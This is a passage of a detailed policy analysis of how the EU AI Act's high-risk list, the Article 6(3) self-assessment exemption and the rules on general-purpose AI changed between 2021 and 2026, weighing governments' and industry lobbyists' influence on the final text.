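| Slovenian presidency text, November 2021 | "premium setting, underwritings and claims assessments" for any insurance | Not listed | Task allocation only if based on "individual behavior or personal traits or characteristics" |
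| Council general approach, December 2022 | "risk assessment and pricing" of individuals for life and health insurance, with small providers exempt | Not listed | Same limit on task allocation |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Decisions on eligibility for life and health insurance | Social media platforms designated as very large | Same limit; adds systems that "materially influence" decisions |
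| AI Act, June 2024 | "risk assessment and pricing" of individuals for life and health insurance | Not listed | Same limit; adds decisions on the terms of work |

### Insurance and credit scoring

The Commission's proposal listed credit scoring but not insurance. Austria argued that an insurer's assessment of an individual threatens fundamental rights about as much as a credit score does, and Poland and Slovakia also wanted insurance on the list. On 29 November 2021, about a month after the deadline for comments, Slovenia's presidency added insurance of every kind, warning of "financial exclusion and discrimination" if insurers used badly designed systems. The Council of the EU records that the presidency said it had based its text on the governments' submissions and discussions, so the documents link the new entry to governments. Austria had also proposed entries for personalised pricing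 and for systems that rate customers by their history of complaints, but it did not get everything it asked for.

The German insurers' association GDV published its objections on 26 January 2022. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the insurance software company msg, GDV argued that the industry was already strictly regulated, that insurers price by risk whether or not they use AI, and that customers can always have a decision reviewed. GDV's *Compromise proposal on the EU's legal framework for artificial intelligence* opposes classing the industry's varied uses of AI as high-risk "across the board".

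The argument about reviews is the weakest of these, because a customer who receives a high quote rarely knows what other people pay and so has little reason to ask for a review. Pricing by risk is older than AI, but a model trained on large amounts of personal data may find new proxies for illness, such as shopping habits, that no actuary would have used.

By September 2022 insurance was off the list again. Holistic AI's *The Evolution of Requirements for Insurtech Under the EU AI Act* attributes the removal to Czechia's presidency. On 19 October the presidency restored what the Council of the EU called "some specific use cases". Holistic AI reports that this October text already covered only life and health insurance, but PYMNTS, a payments news site, describes the narrowing as a final adjustment in November. PYMNTS also calls insurance "a heated topic" among the governments. The presidency's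 October note does not name the governments that wanted insurance back.

Insurance Europe, the European insurers' federation, protested on the day the Council adopted its position. Its *Insurers criticise inclusion of sector in AI Act high-risk list* (2022) complains that insurance was the only sector, apart from a restricted entry on digital infrastructure, that the Council had added without an impact assessment. The complaint is fair as a point about procedure, but it would apply equally to anything else that legislators add to a Commission proposal, and it does not address whether the systems cause harm.

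During the trilogue, in September 2023, Insurance Europe made four requests about the entry:

- It wanted insurance off the list. The negotiators refused.
- Failing that, it preferred Parliament's wording on eligibility. The final Act uses the Council's wording instead.
- It wanted an exception for life insurance products that are partly investments. The final entry contains none.
- It opposed the Council's exemption for micro and small providers, because risk depends on a system's use and not on the size of the firm. The negotiators dropped the exemption, which also spared large insurers competition from exempt start-ups.

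Both wordings cover a system that rejects a life insurance applicant with diabetes. If the system accepts her but quotes four times the standard premium, the Council's wording clearly applies, but an insurer could argue that Parliament's does not, because she was eligible all along. The negotiators were right to choose the Council's wording, since a high enough price excludes people just as a refusal does.

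Insurers still ended up in a much better position than in November 2021. Motor, property and liability insurance are not on the list, as the insurance pricing blog Burning Cost (2026) points out. Their omission matches GDV's complaint about blanket treatment, but nothing else links the two. Legislators also had their own reasons to leave them out. Finland had warned in 2021, before insurance had an entry, that the vague heading on essential services might accidentally cover compulsory motor insurance. Losing access to health cover is also usually more serious than paying too much to insure a car.

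The link between industry and a government's request is clearer for credit scoring, but the request failed. In 2021 Czechia asked for credit scoring to be removed from the list and stated in writing, as governments seldom do, that its finance ministry considered the entry redundant "on the basis of consultation with the market". The ministry argued that a planned consumer credit law would already let borrowers demand human intervention, an explanation and a chance to contest the result. Those rights help a borrower after the bank has run the system, whereas the AI Act requires representative data and testing before the provider sells it. The general approach that Czechia drafted a year later kept credit scoring on the list.

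The list still includes creditworthiness assessment, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Banks have had more success with the definition of an AI system, through the guidelines' treatment of logistic regression.

### Recommender systems of very large platforms

Recommender systems choose which posts or videos a person sees next. Slovakia raised the subject in its 2021 comments, listing "tools of attention economy" among the uses missing from Annex III. It thought the draft Digital Services Act did not specifically address the use of AI, so the AI Act would have to. The Council never added such an entry.

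Parliament added social media recommender systems to the high-risk list in spring 2023. The entry was already in the text that committees approved on 11 May, according to Deloitte. Chambers and Partners summarise it as covering social media platforms designated as very large under the Digital Services Act, when they recommend content made by users. Very large platforms have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Those the Commission had designated that April included Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat.

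Parliament put the entry under the heading for justice and democratic processes, next to a new entry on AI intended to influence elections (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023). Only the election entry is in the final Act. It is a poor substitute for the other because it depends on what a provider intends. A company that builds a feed to keep people watching does not intend to influence their votes, even if the feed has that effect.

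The final Digital Services Act regulates recommender systems directly, which is the best argument for leaving them off the high-risk list. Very large platforms must assess each year how their recommender systems affect elections, public debate and children, and reduce the risks they find. They must also pay for an independent audit and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Most providers of systems on the Annex III list, by contrast, check their own compliance. The high-risk duties also suit decisions about one person at a time, such as lending or hiring, and it is hard to say what human oversight would mean for a feed that ranks millions of posts an hour.

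Supporters of the entry could answer that the Digital Services Act lets platforms largely decide how to describe and reduce their own risks. It also lacks the AI Act's detailed rules on training data and automatic logs. Such rules would have been useful, but they hardly justify a second set of duties for the same feeds. Slovakia's objection was reasonable in 2021 but much weaker by 2023.

The largest platforms had an obvious interest in having this entry deleted, but there is little evidence that they lobbied against it. Corporate Europe Observatory mentions no request to delete it in its account of the trilogue. Spotify told the Commission it was concerned about "the high-risk categories" without naming one. Parliament's entry would not have covered Spotify anyway, since the Commission had not designated the company as a very large platform. Snap ran a designated platform, but its recorded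 objection concerned biometric categorisation. Meta's table of suggestions might contain a request on recommender systems.

The case falls below the lowest step of the scale because no request is documented. The Council had never accepted the entry, so its governments may simply have kept to their own text.

### Recruitment and worker management

The White Paper listed employment as a high-risk use, and so has every text since. The Commission's main reason was that AI systems used in employment can shape people's careers and livelihoods, and may repeat old patterns of discrimination against women, older workers or ethnic minorities. Sweden replied in 2021 that AI can also protect applicants from human error and bias. It added that, under the broad definition of AI then proposed, all IT systems used for recruitment would be high-risk. Poland wanted to limit the recruitment entry to systems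 that make hiring decisions or directly support them.

Sweden was right about the definition, which the Council later narrowed. Its other argument is less convincing. A recruitment tool may well be fairer than a tired manager, but an employer cannot know this unless someone has tested the tool, and the high-risk rules require testing.

Uber told the Commission it was "problematic" that all AI systems used in employment counted as high-risk, without a case-by-case assessment. This overstated the proposal's scope, which was limited to listed uses and would not have included software that prints payslips. But the list did include all task allocation, and Uber's app allocates a task every time it offers a driver a trip. Treating its drivers as self-employed would not have exempted Uber, because a recital extended the employment category to people who work through platforms.

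The limit on task allocation came from a government. France commented in 2021 that "Not all task allocation should fall under high risk" and proposed adding the words "based on individual behavior". Slovenia's text of 29 November contains those words, followed by "or personal traits or characteristics", and the final Act keeps the whole phrase with British spelling. The matching words are evidence that the limit came from France, though other governments may have suggested them too in comments that the Council blacked out. Nothing published connects France's suggestion to Uber.

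The change could still benefit a ride-hailing company, because a program that offers each trip to the nearest free driver presumably does not allocate tasks by behaviour or personal traits. A program that favours drivers who seldom decline trips remains high-risk because it allocates tasks by behaviour. A program that monitors and evaluates drivers also remains high-risk, however it assigns trips.

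The final Act widened the entry in another respect by adding decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship, which could cover software that sets each driver's pay. The list itself did not give Uber a general case-by-case assessment, but a separate exemption in Article 6(3) later gave providers something close to it.

Other laws cover less of this entry than the Digital Services Act covers of Parliament's entry on recommender systems. Data protection law restricts decisions that a machine takes alone, but an employer can often avoid the restriction by having a recruiter review the ranking. A 2024 directive on platform work, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to put into national law, regulates automated management in more detail. But most of its rules protect only people who work through platforms, so it would do little for an office worker whose employer scores her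 performance by software.

### Changing the list

The Commission can now change Annex III without a new law by adopting a delegated act under Article 7. The act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The Commission may add a use only if it falls within one of the annex's eight areas and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. Adding a ninth area would require ordinary legislation. The Commission could therefore add motor insurance, which arguably belongs with essential private services, if it could show a comparable risk.

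The 2021 proposal let the Commission add entries to the list but not remove them. The Council introduced removal in its general approach. The final Act allows removal only if a use no longer poses a significant risk and the change would not lower the overall level of protection. Czechia had objected to the Commission's power over the list in 2021 and wanted the list in the body of the law, where only Parliament and the Council could change it. Under the adopted version, an industry that failed to get its entry removed during the negotiations can try again by lobbying the Commission alone.

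Slovenia's text and the general approach required the Commission to review the list every two years, while the final Act requires a review every year. In a summer 2025 consultation, the Commission asked whether any entries needed changing. The Digital Omnibus on AI then postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027.

Guidelines can also change how much an entry covers, although they cannot remove it. Lehtmets reports in a newsletter for insurers that the Commission published draft guidelines on each listed use on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. Hadjistyllis (2026) writes in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary for the European actuaries' association, that the guidelines will decide whether life and health insurers' pricing models fall within the Act. If the Commission accepts the association's view that generalised linear models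 are not AI systems, life and health insurance will remain on the list, but the high-risk duties will not apply to many of the models that set premiums.

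## The exemption that providers apply to themselves

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, any system with a use on the Annex III list was high-risk. Under the final Act, the provider of a listed system may conclude that the system poses no significant risk and sell it without meeting the high-risk requirements, and no authority has to agree first. This exemption, in Article 6(3), is available in all eight areas of the list, so it could exempt more systems than removing any single entry would.

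### From automatic classification to a filter

The wordings in the first four rows come from a Council of the EU note of 25 September 2023 that sets the institutions' texts side by side.

| Text | When a listed system is not high-risk | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Never | Not applicable |
| Council general approach, December 2022 | Its output is "purely accessory" to the decision and so unlikely to lead to a significant risk | Nothing specific |
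| Parliament's position, June 2023 | It poses no significant risk of harm | Notify an authority, which has three months to object |
| Compromise "filter", September 2023 | It meets one of three conditions and does no profiling | Document the assessment and register the system |
| AI Act, June 2024 | It poses no significant risk, meets one of four conditions and does no profiling | Document the assessment and register the system |
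| AI Act as amended, July 2026 | As in 2024 | As in 2024, but with less information in the register |

The Council's word "accessory" meant that the output hardly mattered to the decision. A recital gave translation for information and document management as examples.

Estonia objected to this test in October 2022, in the Council of the European Union's *MEMBER STATE comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA*. It argued that systems which only advise a human decision-maker had caused some of the most serious fundamental rights problems so far, and that a provider cannot know in advance how much weight its customers will give to an output. Estonia expected some providers to write into their contracts that customers may use a system only in an accessory way, whatever they did with it in practice. It wanted an explicit list of harmless uses instead.

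Estonia changed the text in 2022, although it did not get its list. The presidency's draft made a listed system high-risk "if" its output was not purely accessory. Estonia proposed "unless" the output was purely accessory, to make clear that this was a limited exception, and the general approach uses that structure. The general approach also repeats 28 consecutive words of Estonia's suggested text on what the Commission should later specify.

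Parliament proposed instead that a listed system would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that saw no such risk would send the national authority a reasoned notification, which could be a single page, and could start selling the next day. If the authority objected within three months, the provider could be fined for having sold a misclassified system in the meantime.

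The filter of September 2023 combined the two approaches. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes it to the Commission, which was supposed to act as a broker in the trilogue. Listed systems were high-risk by default, as the Council wanted, but the vague "accessory" test gave way to three conditions:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task "of low complexity"
- it confirms or improves an accessory factor in a human assessment without replacing that assessment
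- it does preparatory work for an assessment

A system that profiles people would always be high-risk. The Council's recital had said only that profiling should "not typically" count as accessory.

According to the Council of the EU, the remaining disagreement was that Parliament wanted looser conditions, so that providers would have more freedom to classify their own systems. Parliament's test for the exemption had been more permissive than the Council's from the start, though its procedure was stricter. This does not fit the usual picture of a protective Parliament and a permissive Council.

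A later Council of the EU note records that the trilogue of 2 and 3 October ended without agreement on classification. The negotiators tried again on 24 October. Two days later, *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reported that the negotiators had agreed on the wording of Article 6.

The final Act is looser than the September text in some respects. It drops the words "of low complexity", removes the mention of an accessory factor from the second condition, and adds a new condition for systems that look for patterns in past decisions. It is stricter in requiring that an exempt system not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

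### Two recruitment tools under the four conditions

The law firm Paul Weiss (2026) describes two requirements that a listed system must meet to escape the high-risk label. It must pose no significant risk of harm, and it must do at least one of the following:

- perform only a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicates in a pile of applications
- improve the result of something a person has already finished, such as the style of a drafted letter
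- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating documents that somebody will then evaluate

None of the four conditions exempts a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate a person, for instance by predicting their performance at work.

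Suppose a software company sells employers two programs. One sorts job applications into complete and incomplete by checking for a CV, a cover letter and the required certificates. The other ranks the candidates based on their applications. Both arguably fall under the Annex III entry on recruitment, which includes software that analyses and filters job applications.

| Test | Sorting by completeness | Ranking applicants |
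|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Yes | No, because it judges the candidates |
| Improves finished human work | No | No, even if a recruiter chose the pool |
| Detects patterns in past decisions | No | No |
| Preparatory task | Probably | Arguably, if a recruiter decides later |
| Profiling | No | Yes |
| Result | Exempt, if it does not affect who is considered | High-risk |

The profiling rule prevents the company in the second case from using the exemption. Without it, the company could call its ranking "preparatory" because a recruiter makes the final choice. But a recruiter with 500 applications and a ranked list may never open the bottom 400, in which case the program has effectively rejected those people.

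The completeness sorter can also lose its exemption. If 60 of the 500 applications lack a certificate and the program puts them in a folder for a recruiter to follow up, it has hardly influenced the outcome. But if it automatically rejects those 60, it has determined the outcome for all of them, including a refugee who cannot obtain her diploma because her university no longer exists. The task is equally narrow and procedural in both versions, so the requirement of no significant risk has to exclude the second.

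To use the exemption, the company must write down its reasoning before it sells the program, enter the program in the EU database, and hand over the written assessment if an authority asks. An authority that disagrees can order the company to comply with the high-risk rules. The company risks a fine if it ignores the order or if it misclassified the program to avoid those rules. An honest mistake, corrected in time, should therefore not lead to a fine. Parliament's version made no distinction based on the company's motives.

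The Commission may add or modify conditions if concrete and reliable evidence shows that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that the deletion is necessary to maintain protection. An industry can therefore lobby the Commission for a wider exemption, as it can for changes to the list.

### What companies and their critics wanted

Other companies also wanted the case-by-case assessment that Uber sought. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that many had long wanted either to remove the high-risk categories or to make the risk assessment more flexible, preferably with the developer carrying it out. A week before the Council adopted its position, BusinessEurope praised the governments' decisions on high-risk classification but remained unhappy with the Act's overall direction.

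Microsoft made the most specific request. It supported Parliament's approach but not the duty to notify authorities, which it said could cause enforcement problems because authorities lacked resources. It preferred that companies keep the assessment internal and show it to an authority only when asked.

Campaigners drew the opposite conclusion from the same shortage of resources and wanted the 2021 rule back. In a statement published in Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), 118 organisations predicted that authorities would be unable to monitor self-assessments properly. They also expected national authorities to interpret the exemption in different ways, and unscrupulous developers to gain an advantage over those that complied.

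Their argument is stronger. If an authority has too few staff to read one-page notifications, it will hardly have enough to find misclassified systems that nobody has told it about. But Microsoft's point shows a weakness in Parliament's procedure, because companies might have treated three months of silence from an overworked office as approval.

Corporate Europe Observatory presents the statement as a reaction to the filter, but the statement's notes describe the Council's and Parliament's earlier texts and do not mention the three conditions or the ban on exempting profiling. The statement's examples of high-risk AI are systems that monitor students, assess creditworthiness, evaluate job-seekers and determine access to welfare. Most such systems evaluate individuals from their personal data, so the ban on exempting profiling would keep them high-risk. The objection that a company "subject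 to the law" decides whether the law applies to it still holds for the final Act.

Parliament's own lawyers raised a similar objection on 13 October 2023, between the two October trilogues. They wrote that the compromise "leaves wide room to producers to decide autonomously" whether their systems are high-risk, and that this seemed to conflict with the Act's general aim. Corporate Europe Observatory and press reports called the document a legal opinion. But Schmalenberger (2023) asked Parliament for a copy in *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'*, and Parliament replied that its Legal Service had established no formal opinion. The document was an informal non-paper, which Parliament then published. Its informal status may have made it easier to set aside. Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act* reports that leading members of Parliament revised the classification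 rules but kept the filter.

Supporters of an exemption reply that automatic classification burdens the providers of trivial tools. Without an exemption, the provider of the completeness sorter would need a risk management system and a conformity assessment for a program that checks whether a file is attached. CCIA, a technology industry association, objects more broadly to the Act's high-risk classification, and published a study in which Martin Ebers found that the classification lacks adequate empirical support and will lead to overregulation.

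Estonia had partly answered this in 2022 by pointing out that a program which corrects the grammar of a university's admission letters does not determine who gets a place, so it was never on the list of high-risk uses. Trivial tools are therefore a problem only when their purpose matches an entry, and a short list of exempt tasks is a reasonable way to deal with them. The Act's conditions are better than "purely accessory" or Parliament's open test of significant risk, because an outsider can check whether a program does what a condition describes. Its procedure is weaker than Parliament's, since no authority has to review the provider's reasoning before or after the sale.

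### The dispute over registration

That weakness makes the EU database important. The registration form in the September 2023 compromise covered the provider's name, the system's trade name and intended purpose, the condition the provider relied on, and a short summary of its reasons. With this information, an authority can pick out doubtful cases, and a journalist or trade union can challenge them. Entries on police, migration and border control systems go into a part of the database that the public cannot see.

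In November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission proposed abolishing registration for systems that providers had exempted. Providers would still have had to document their assessments and show them to authorities on request. Microsoft had asked for almost exactly this arrangement in 2023, but that is weak evidence that it was behind the proposal, because the Commission was trying to reduce paperwork throughout the package and many companies would have welcomed the change.

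Removing the registration requirement would have saved providers little, since they have to write the assessment anyway and registering it means copying a few lines into a database. The loss of oversight would have been much larger, because an authority cannot request a document about a system it does not know exists. EDRi and its partner organisations argued that companies could have avoided central duties "with almost no public trace".

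In the final text of July 2026, Parliament and the Council kept the registration duty but simplified it. Paul Weiss says they did so after pushback from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data. EDRi calls the original proposal one of the worst proposals in the package and welcomes its defeat, but objects that providers will now upload less information. Regulators and affected people will therefore have less information when they check a classification.

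### The draft guidelines of 2026

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The draft, which *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) calls "long awaited", appeared in May. It covers only how to decide whether a system is high-risk, and leaves the resulting duties to later guidelines.

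The Commission had consulted stakeholders in the summer of 2025, and the responses show how unsure users of AI were about the exemption. AFME, a lobby for large banks, accepted in its *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025) that software which screens and ranks job candidates is high-risk and meets none of the conditions for the exemption. It gave the same answer for a workflow in which recruiters first choose a pool of candidates and the AI then ranks them, so it did not argue that having a human in the process was enough.

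AFME was less sure about AI tools that human resources staff use to write summaries. It asked whether such a tool would be exempt or would not be part of recruitment at all. An exempt tool needs a written assessment and an entry in the database, while a tool outside the list needs neither. If small tools like these count as exempt, a bank with hundreds of them could need hundreds of assessments.

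AFME also asked about a system that screens loan applications before a person decides: "What percentage of influence is considered material?" No percentage would work, because the system's influence can differ between applicants. If it filters out a third of them and staff decide freely about the rest, its average influence looks modest, but it has fully decided the outcome for that third.

In the draft, the Commission reads the exemption narrowly. Paul Weiss picks out several points:

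- **Administrative recruitment tools** may fall outside the high-risk category if they do not limit access to jobs or cause discrimination. This supports exempting the completeness sorter, as long as it rejects nobody.
- **AI agents**, which carry out a series of steps on their own, count as one system. A hiring agent whose parts separately collect CVs, extract dates and rank candidates cannot be exempt merely because the first two parts would be.
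- **Contract terms** that forbid high-risk uses are not enough if the provider's documentation or marketing makes such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The provider has to exclude them "clearly, concretely and coherently" in all its materials.

The last point addresses much the same trick that Estonia predicted in 2022. It also answers AFME's question about whether providers of general-purpose systems must actively prevent high-risk uses, or whether only the purpose they designed for counts.

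Neither side was satisfied. MLex reports that business groups still see legal uncertainty and fear that more systems will be classified as high-risk. CDT Europe wants clearer interpretations of key provisions and, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, warned that several examples could lead to inconsistent application. AFME's later objection to the student grade calculator fits both complaints, because even an exempt calculator would need a written assessment and a database entry.

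The guidelines were still a draft in late July 2026, after the consultation. Like the Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system, the final version will not be binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow it. Because providers classify their own systems, many will presumably treat the Commission's examples as rules.

### How far the evidence supports a lobbying victory

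On the day of the last trilogue in December 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) cited self-assessment as proof that large technology companies had already won a victory. The companies did get a form of what they wanted, but the evidence does not show that lobbying created the exemption. It first appeared in Council drafts that governments negotiated in 2022, and its wording does not resemble the general calls for flexibility.

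The case for lobbying influence is stronger for the 2023 filter and the decision to drop prior notification. Microsoft and Google sent position papers to governments during the trilogue, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that lobby meetings with the Commission on AI peaked in June and July, shortly before the filter appeared. The final Act lets providers keep the assessment and hand it over on request, as Microsoft proposed. The case therefore reaches the middle step, match with timing or access. It does not reach a higher step because the observatory does not date Microsoft's request, and the presidency's text of 25 September already contained the same arrangement. If Microsoft wrote later, it was supporting something the negotiators had already drafted. Microsoft also did not get everything it wanted, because the Act requires registration.

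The clearest documentary evidence points to Estonia, which proposed a sentence that survived into the general approach. Other governments may have proposed the same wording, but a match of 28 consecutive words is unlikely to be a coincidence. Estonia was trying to narrow the exemption, and its preferred solution, an explicit list of harmless uses, resembles the conditions that replaced "purely accessory" a year later. This resemblance doesn't establish that Estonia influenced those conditions, since the Commission could have thought of a list by itself.

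The data protection bodies' success in 2026 belongs on the middle step. Parliament and the Council restored registration after these bodies objected. Their official role in advising on EU laws that affect personal data gave them a hearing that most campaign groups lack.

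## General-purpose AI and the high-risk label, 2021 to spring 2023

The high-risk list and its exemption both depend on a system's intended purpose, such as sorting CVs. A large language model that can write a poem, translate a contract or rank job applicants has no such purpose until somebody decides what to use it for. *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes Helen Toner, then a board member of OpenAI, as saying that such models "don't have an inherent use case". *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compares regulating them under the Act to fitting "a square peg into a round hole".

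Legislators could wait until a company put a general-purpose AI system to a high-risk use and then regulate that company, or they could impose duties on the system's original developer because a customer might use it that way.

| Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No mention |
| Slovenian presidency text, November 2021 | Outside the Act until somebody gives it a regulated purpose |
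| French presidency text, June 2022 | Some high-risk requirements if it has possible high-risk uses, unless the provider rules those uses out |
| Council general approach, December 2022 | As in the French text, but the Commission settles the details later |
| Rapporteurs' proposal in Parliament, March 2023 | High-risk if it can produce complex text without human oversight |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Not high-risk by default; separate duties for "foundation models" |

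### The Council's drafts

The Commission at first saw no need to define general-purpose AI, "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to Council minutes that Schyns obtained. Slovenia's presidency introduced the term but kept the Commission's focus on use. Under the Slovenian text, a company that gave a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose became the provider, and the original developer had no duties.

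France's presidency moved part of the burden to developers. They would face lighter requirements than those for ordinary high-risk systems and would check their own compliance. The minutes of a meeting on 17 May 2022 show that some governments welcomed this, while others wanted general-purpose AI to "not be covered by the regulation". The Commission now supported including it.

The French text included an exemption in Article 4c, which OpenAI quoted in a white paper that September. A developer had no duties if it had "explicitly excluded any high-risk uses" in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". Mozilla (2022), which makes the Firefox browser, objected that developers could "shield themselves from responsibility" by excluding those uses in their instructions.

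The general approach kept the exemption and the clause on misuse. The Commission would decide later how the requirements would apply, through an implementing act, which is a set of detailed rules that it adopts under an existing law. It first had to consult and assess the impact, which put the rules at least a year and a half away.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted this text. Governments had already been debating such systems, as MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* points out. But Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators.

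### What companies sent to Brussels and Prague

As early as April 2022, Google vice-president Marian Croak argued at a Politico event sponsored by the company that general-purpose models should not have to meet the high-risk rules. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, and the shadow rapporteur Axel Voss also took part. Google later told the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden" to the developers. In a paper of 11 July 2022, it called general-purpose systems "purpose neutral" and "not themselves high-risk", and said that rules on matters such as data governance and transparency "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice".

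On 27 September 2022, BSA, a software lobby that Microsoft created in 1988, and nine other industry associations published a joint statement urging the EU to drop general-purpose AI from the Act (BSA, 2022). They argued that including it would put "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations" on low-risk AI and harm open-source development.

The statement led to a dispute over who spoke for small firms. Sebastiano Toffaletti, secretary general of the European Digital SME Alliance, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some firms in his network to sign. The alliance saw no benefit for these firms and advised them not to sign, because firms building on developers' models would have to do the compliance work if the developers had no duties. Allied for Startups, which Google and Microsoft sponsor, signed. It replied that its member associations help form its positions and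 that "many European startups are in the scope, too".

Each was right about a different kind of firm. A start-up that trained its own general-purpose model would have had the same duties as Google, while one that built a recruitment tool on Google's model would have benefited from Google's duties. The second kind was probably far more common, because training a large model is expensive. Toffaletti's account of the approaches is also plausible, but no published email shows who asked whom.

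Schyns attributes another submission, an open letter to the Czech presidency, to Microsoft alone, but it came from the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic. The confederation's AI platform sent the *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022) to three Czech ministers on 7 November, while Czechia was drafting the Council's text. Companies and academic institutions also signed it, and Perrigo identifies Microsoft as one of the signatories. The letter is therefore evidence of a shared industry position, not of a private request from Microsoft.

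The signatories argued that general-purpose AI did not need separate rules in the Act. They wanted the Act to treat whoever decides a system's purpose as its provider, and to keep cooperation between developers and their customers voluntary. *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, also opposed including general-purpose AI, and the US government partly opposed it in its non-paper.

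Schyns treats the Council's decision to postpone the details as what the lobbyists wanted. The letter contradicts this, because its signatories complained that leaving key questions to implementing acts would "prolong legal uncertainty". The following September, Microsoft (2023) was still objecting that the general approach would "essentially pre-classify" all general-purpose systems as high-risk. Companies did gain time and a second chance to lobby the Commission, but the governments were divided, and postponement is a common way to settle such disagreements. Postponement does not appear in any published request, so the case falls below the lowest step of the scale.

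### Whether only the deployer knows the use

The industry's strongest argument is practical. According to the Czech letter, developers would have to anticipate hundreds or thousands of applications, and nobody can meet the high-risk requirements "without knowing the purpose". Suppose a small company builds a CV ranker on a large developer's language model. The table compares what each company can do to meet five high-risk duties.

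| Duty | Developer of the model | Company selling the CV ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Knows the model's general weaknesses | Knows that a wrong ranking can cost someone a job |
| Training data | Can inspect and change the data | Controls only the data it adds |
| Accuracy | Can test general abilities | Can test rankings of real applications |
| Human oversight | Does not know who will see the output | Designs the screen that recruiters use |
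| Technical documentation | Can describe the model | Can describe the finished product |

The companies were right about accuracy and human oversight. A general-purpose model has no single accuracy figure that covers both ranking nurses and translating leases, and its developer cannot design the screen a recruiter would use to oversee it in a product that does not exist yet.

The argument fails for training data, because a developer can document where its data came from without knowing the final use. According to Perrigo, supporters of regulation replied that only the developers know how they trained their models, and only they can change them. If a model has learned from the internet to associate engineering with men, the small company may notice that its ranker marks women down. It can adjust its product, but it cannot inspect the text that caused the problem or retrain the model.

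Leaving everything to the customer would also be costly. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) cites a warning from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, that the work could be too much for small businesses, or even impossible. If 500 companies build on one model, each would have to look for the same underlying flaws, which the developer could examine once.

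The Czech letter answered that developers have a commercial interest in helping their customers, and that contracts could divide the work. It proposed giving deployers a right to a written agreement, but only where the developer had already agreed to supply its system for high-risk use. A developer could avoid the agreement by refusing such uses, and a company with ten employees has little power to change Microsoft's terms. The Council of the EU had a better solution. Article 4b of a 2022 Council working paper requires developers to give the "necessary information" to companies building high-risk products, while protecting trade secrets.

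Mozilla also criticised proposals at the opposite extreme, which put all the responsibility on the original developer, even when others adapt its system. A company that adapts a model for hiring can introduce faults that the developer never sees. Each company should therefore be responsible for what it can inspect and change.

### ChatGPT and the high-risk list in Parliament

Members of Parliament tabled amendments in 2022 that covered almost the whole range of possible answers:

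- The Greens and the Left wanted any system with "undetermined or indeterminate" uses to be high-risk.
- The centre-right EPP proposed a limited conformity assessment covering risk management, data governance, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- The liberal Renew group would have required only accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from the original developer.
- The conservative ECR group wanted general-purpose systems to stay outside the Act unless somebody gave them a regulated purpose.

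The rapporteurs, Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had also used their draft report of April 2022 to add an entry to Annex III for AI that generates text which would "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", along with certain deepfakes. The entry attracted little public attention until ChatGPT made it topical. Early in 2023, commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, called it a "last-minute addition", although it was by then almost a year old.

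In March 2023 the rapporteurs proposed the high-risk label for systems that produce complex text without human oversight, such as ChatGPT. They also proposed duties for general-purpose AI more widely. *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* (Meyer, 2023) reports that a company that substantially modified such a system would count as the provider of a high-risk system. Voss objected that the label "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all".

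Voss had a point about the Annex III entry. Whether text looks human is a poor guide to the harm it can do. The entry could have put a program that writes wedding speeches under the same rules as one that assesses asylum claims. Deception about who wrote a text is a problem, but a duty to disclose the use of AI addresses it more directly.

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 67 reported lobbying meetings on AI with Parliament in March 2023, the most of any month that year. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. In April, more than 50 experts and institutions, including campaigners and academics, signed a brief against exempting general-purpose AI from the AI Act. One of them, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, said in Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* that the Act should set a precedent by treating such models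 as high-risk.

On 26 April, Table.Media reported that the rapporteurs had deleted the Annex III entry. Parliament instead adopted separate duties for foundation models, the large models that other companies use to build their products.

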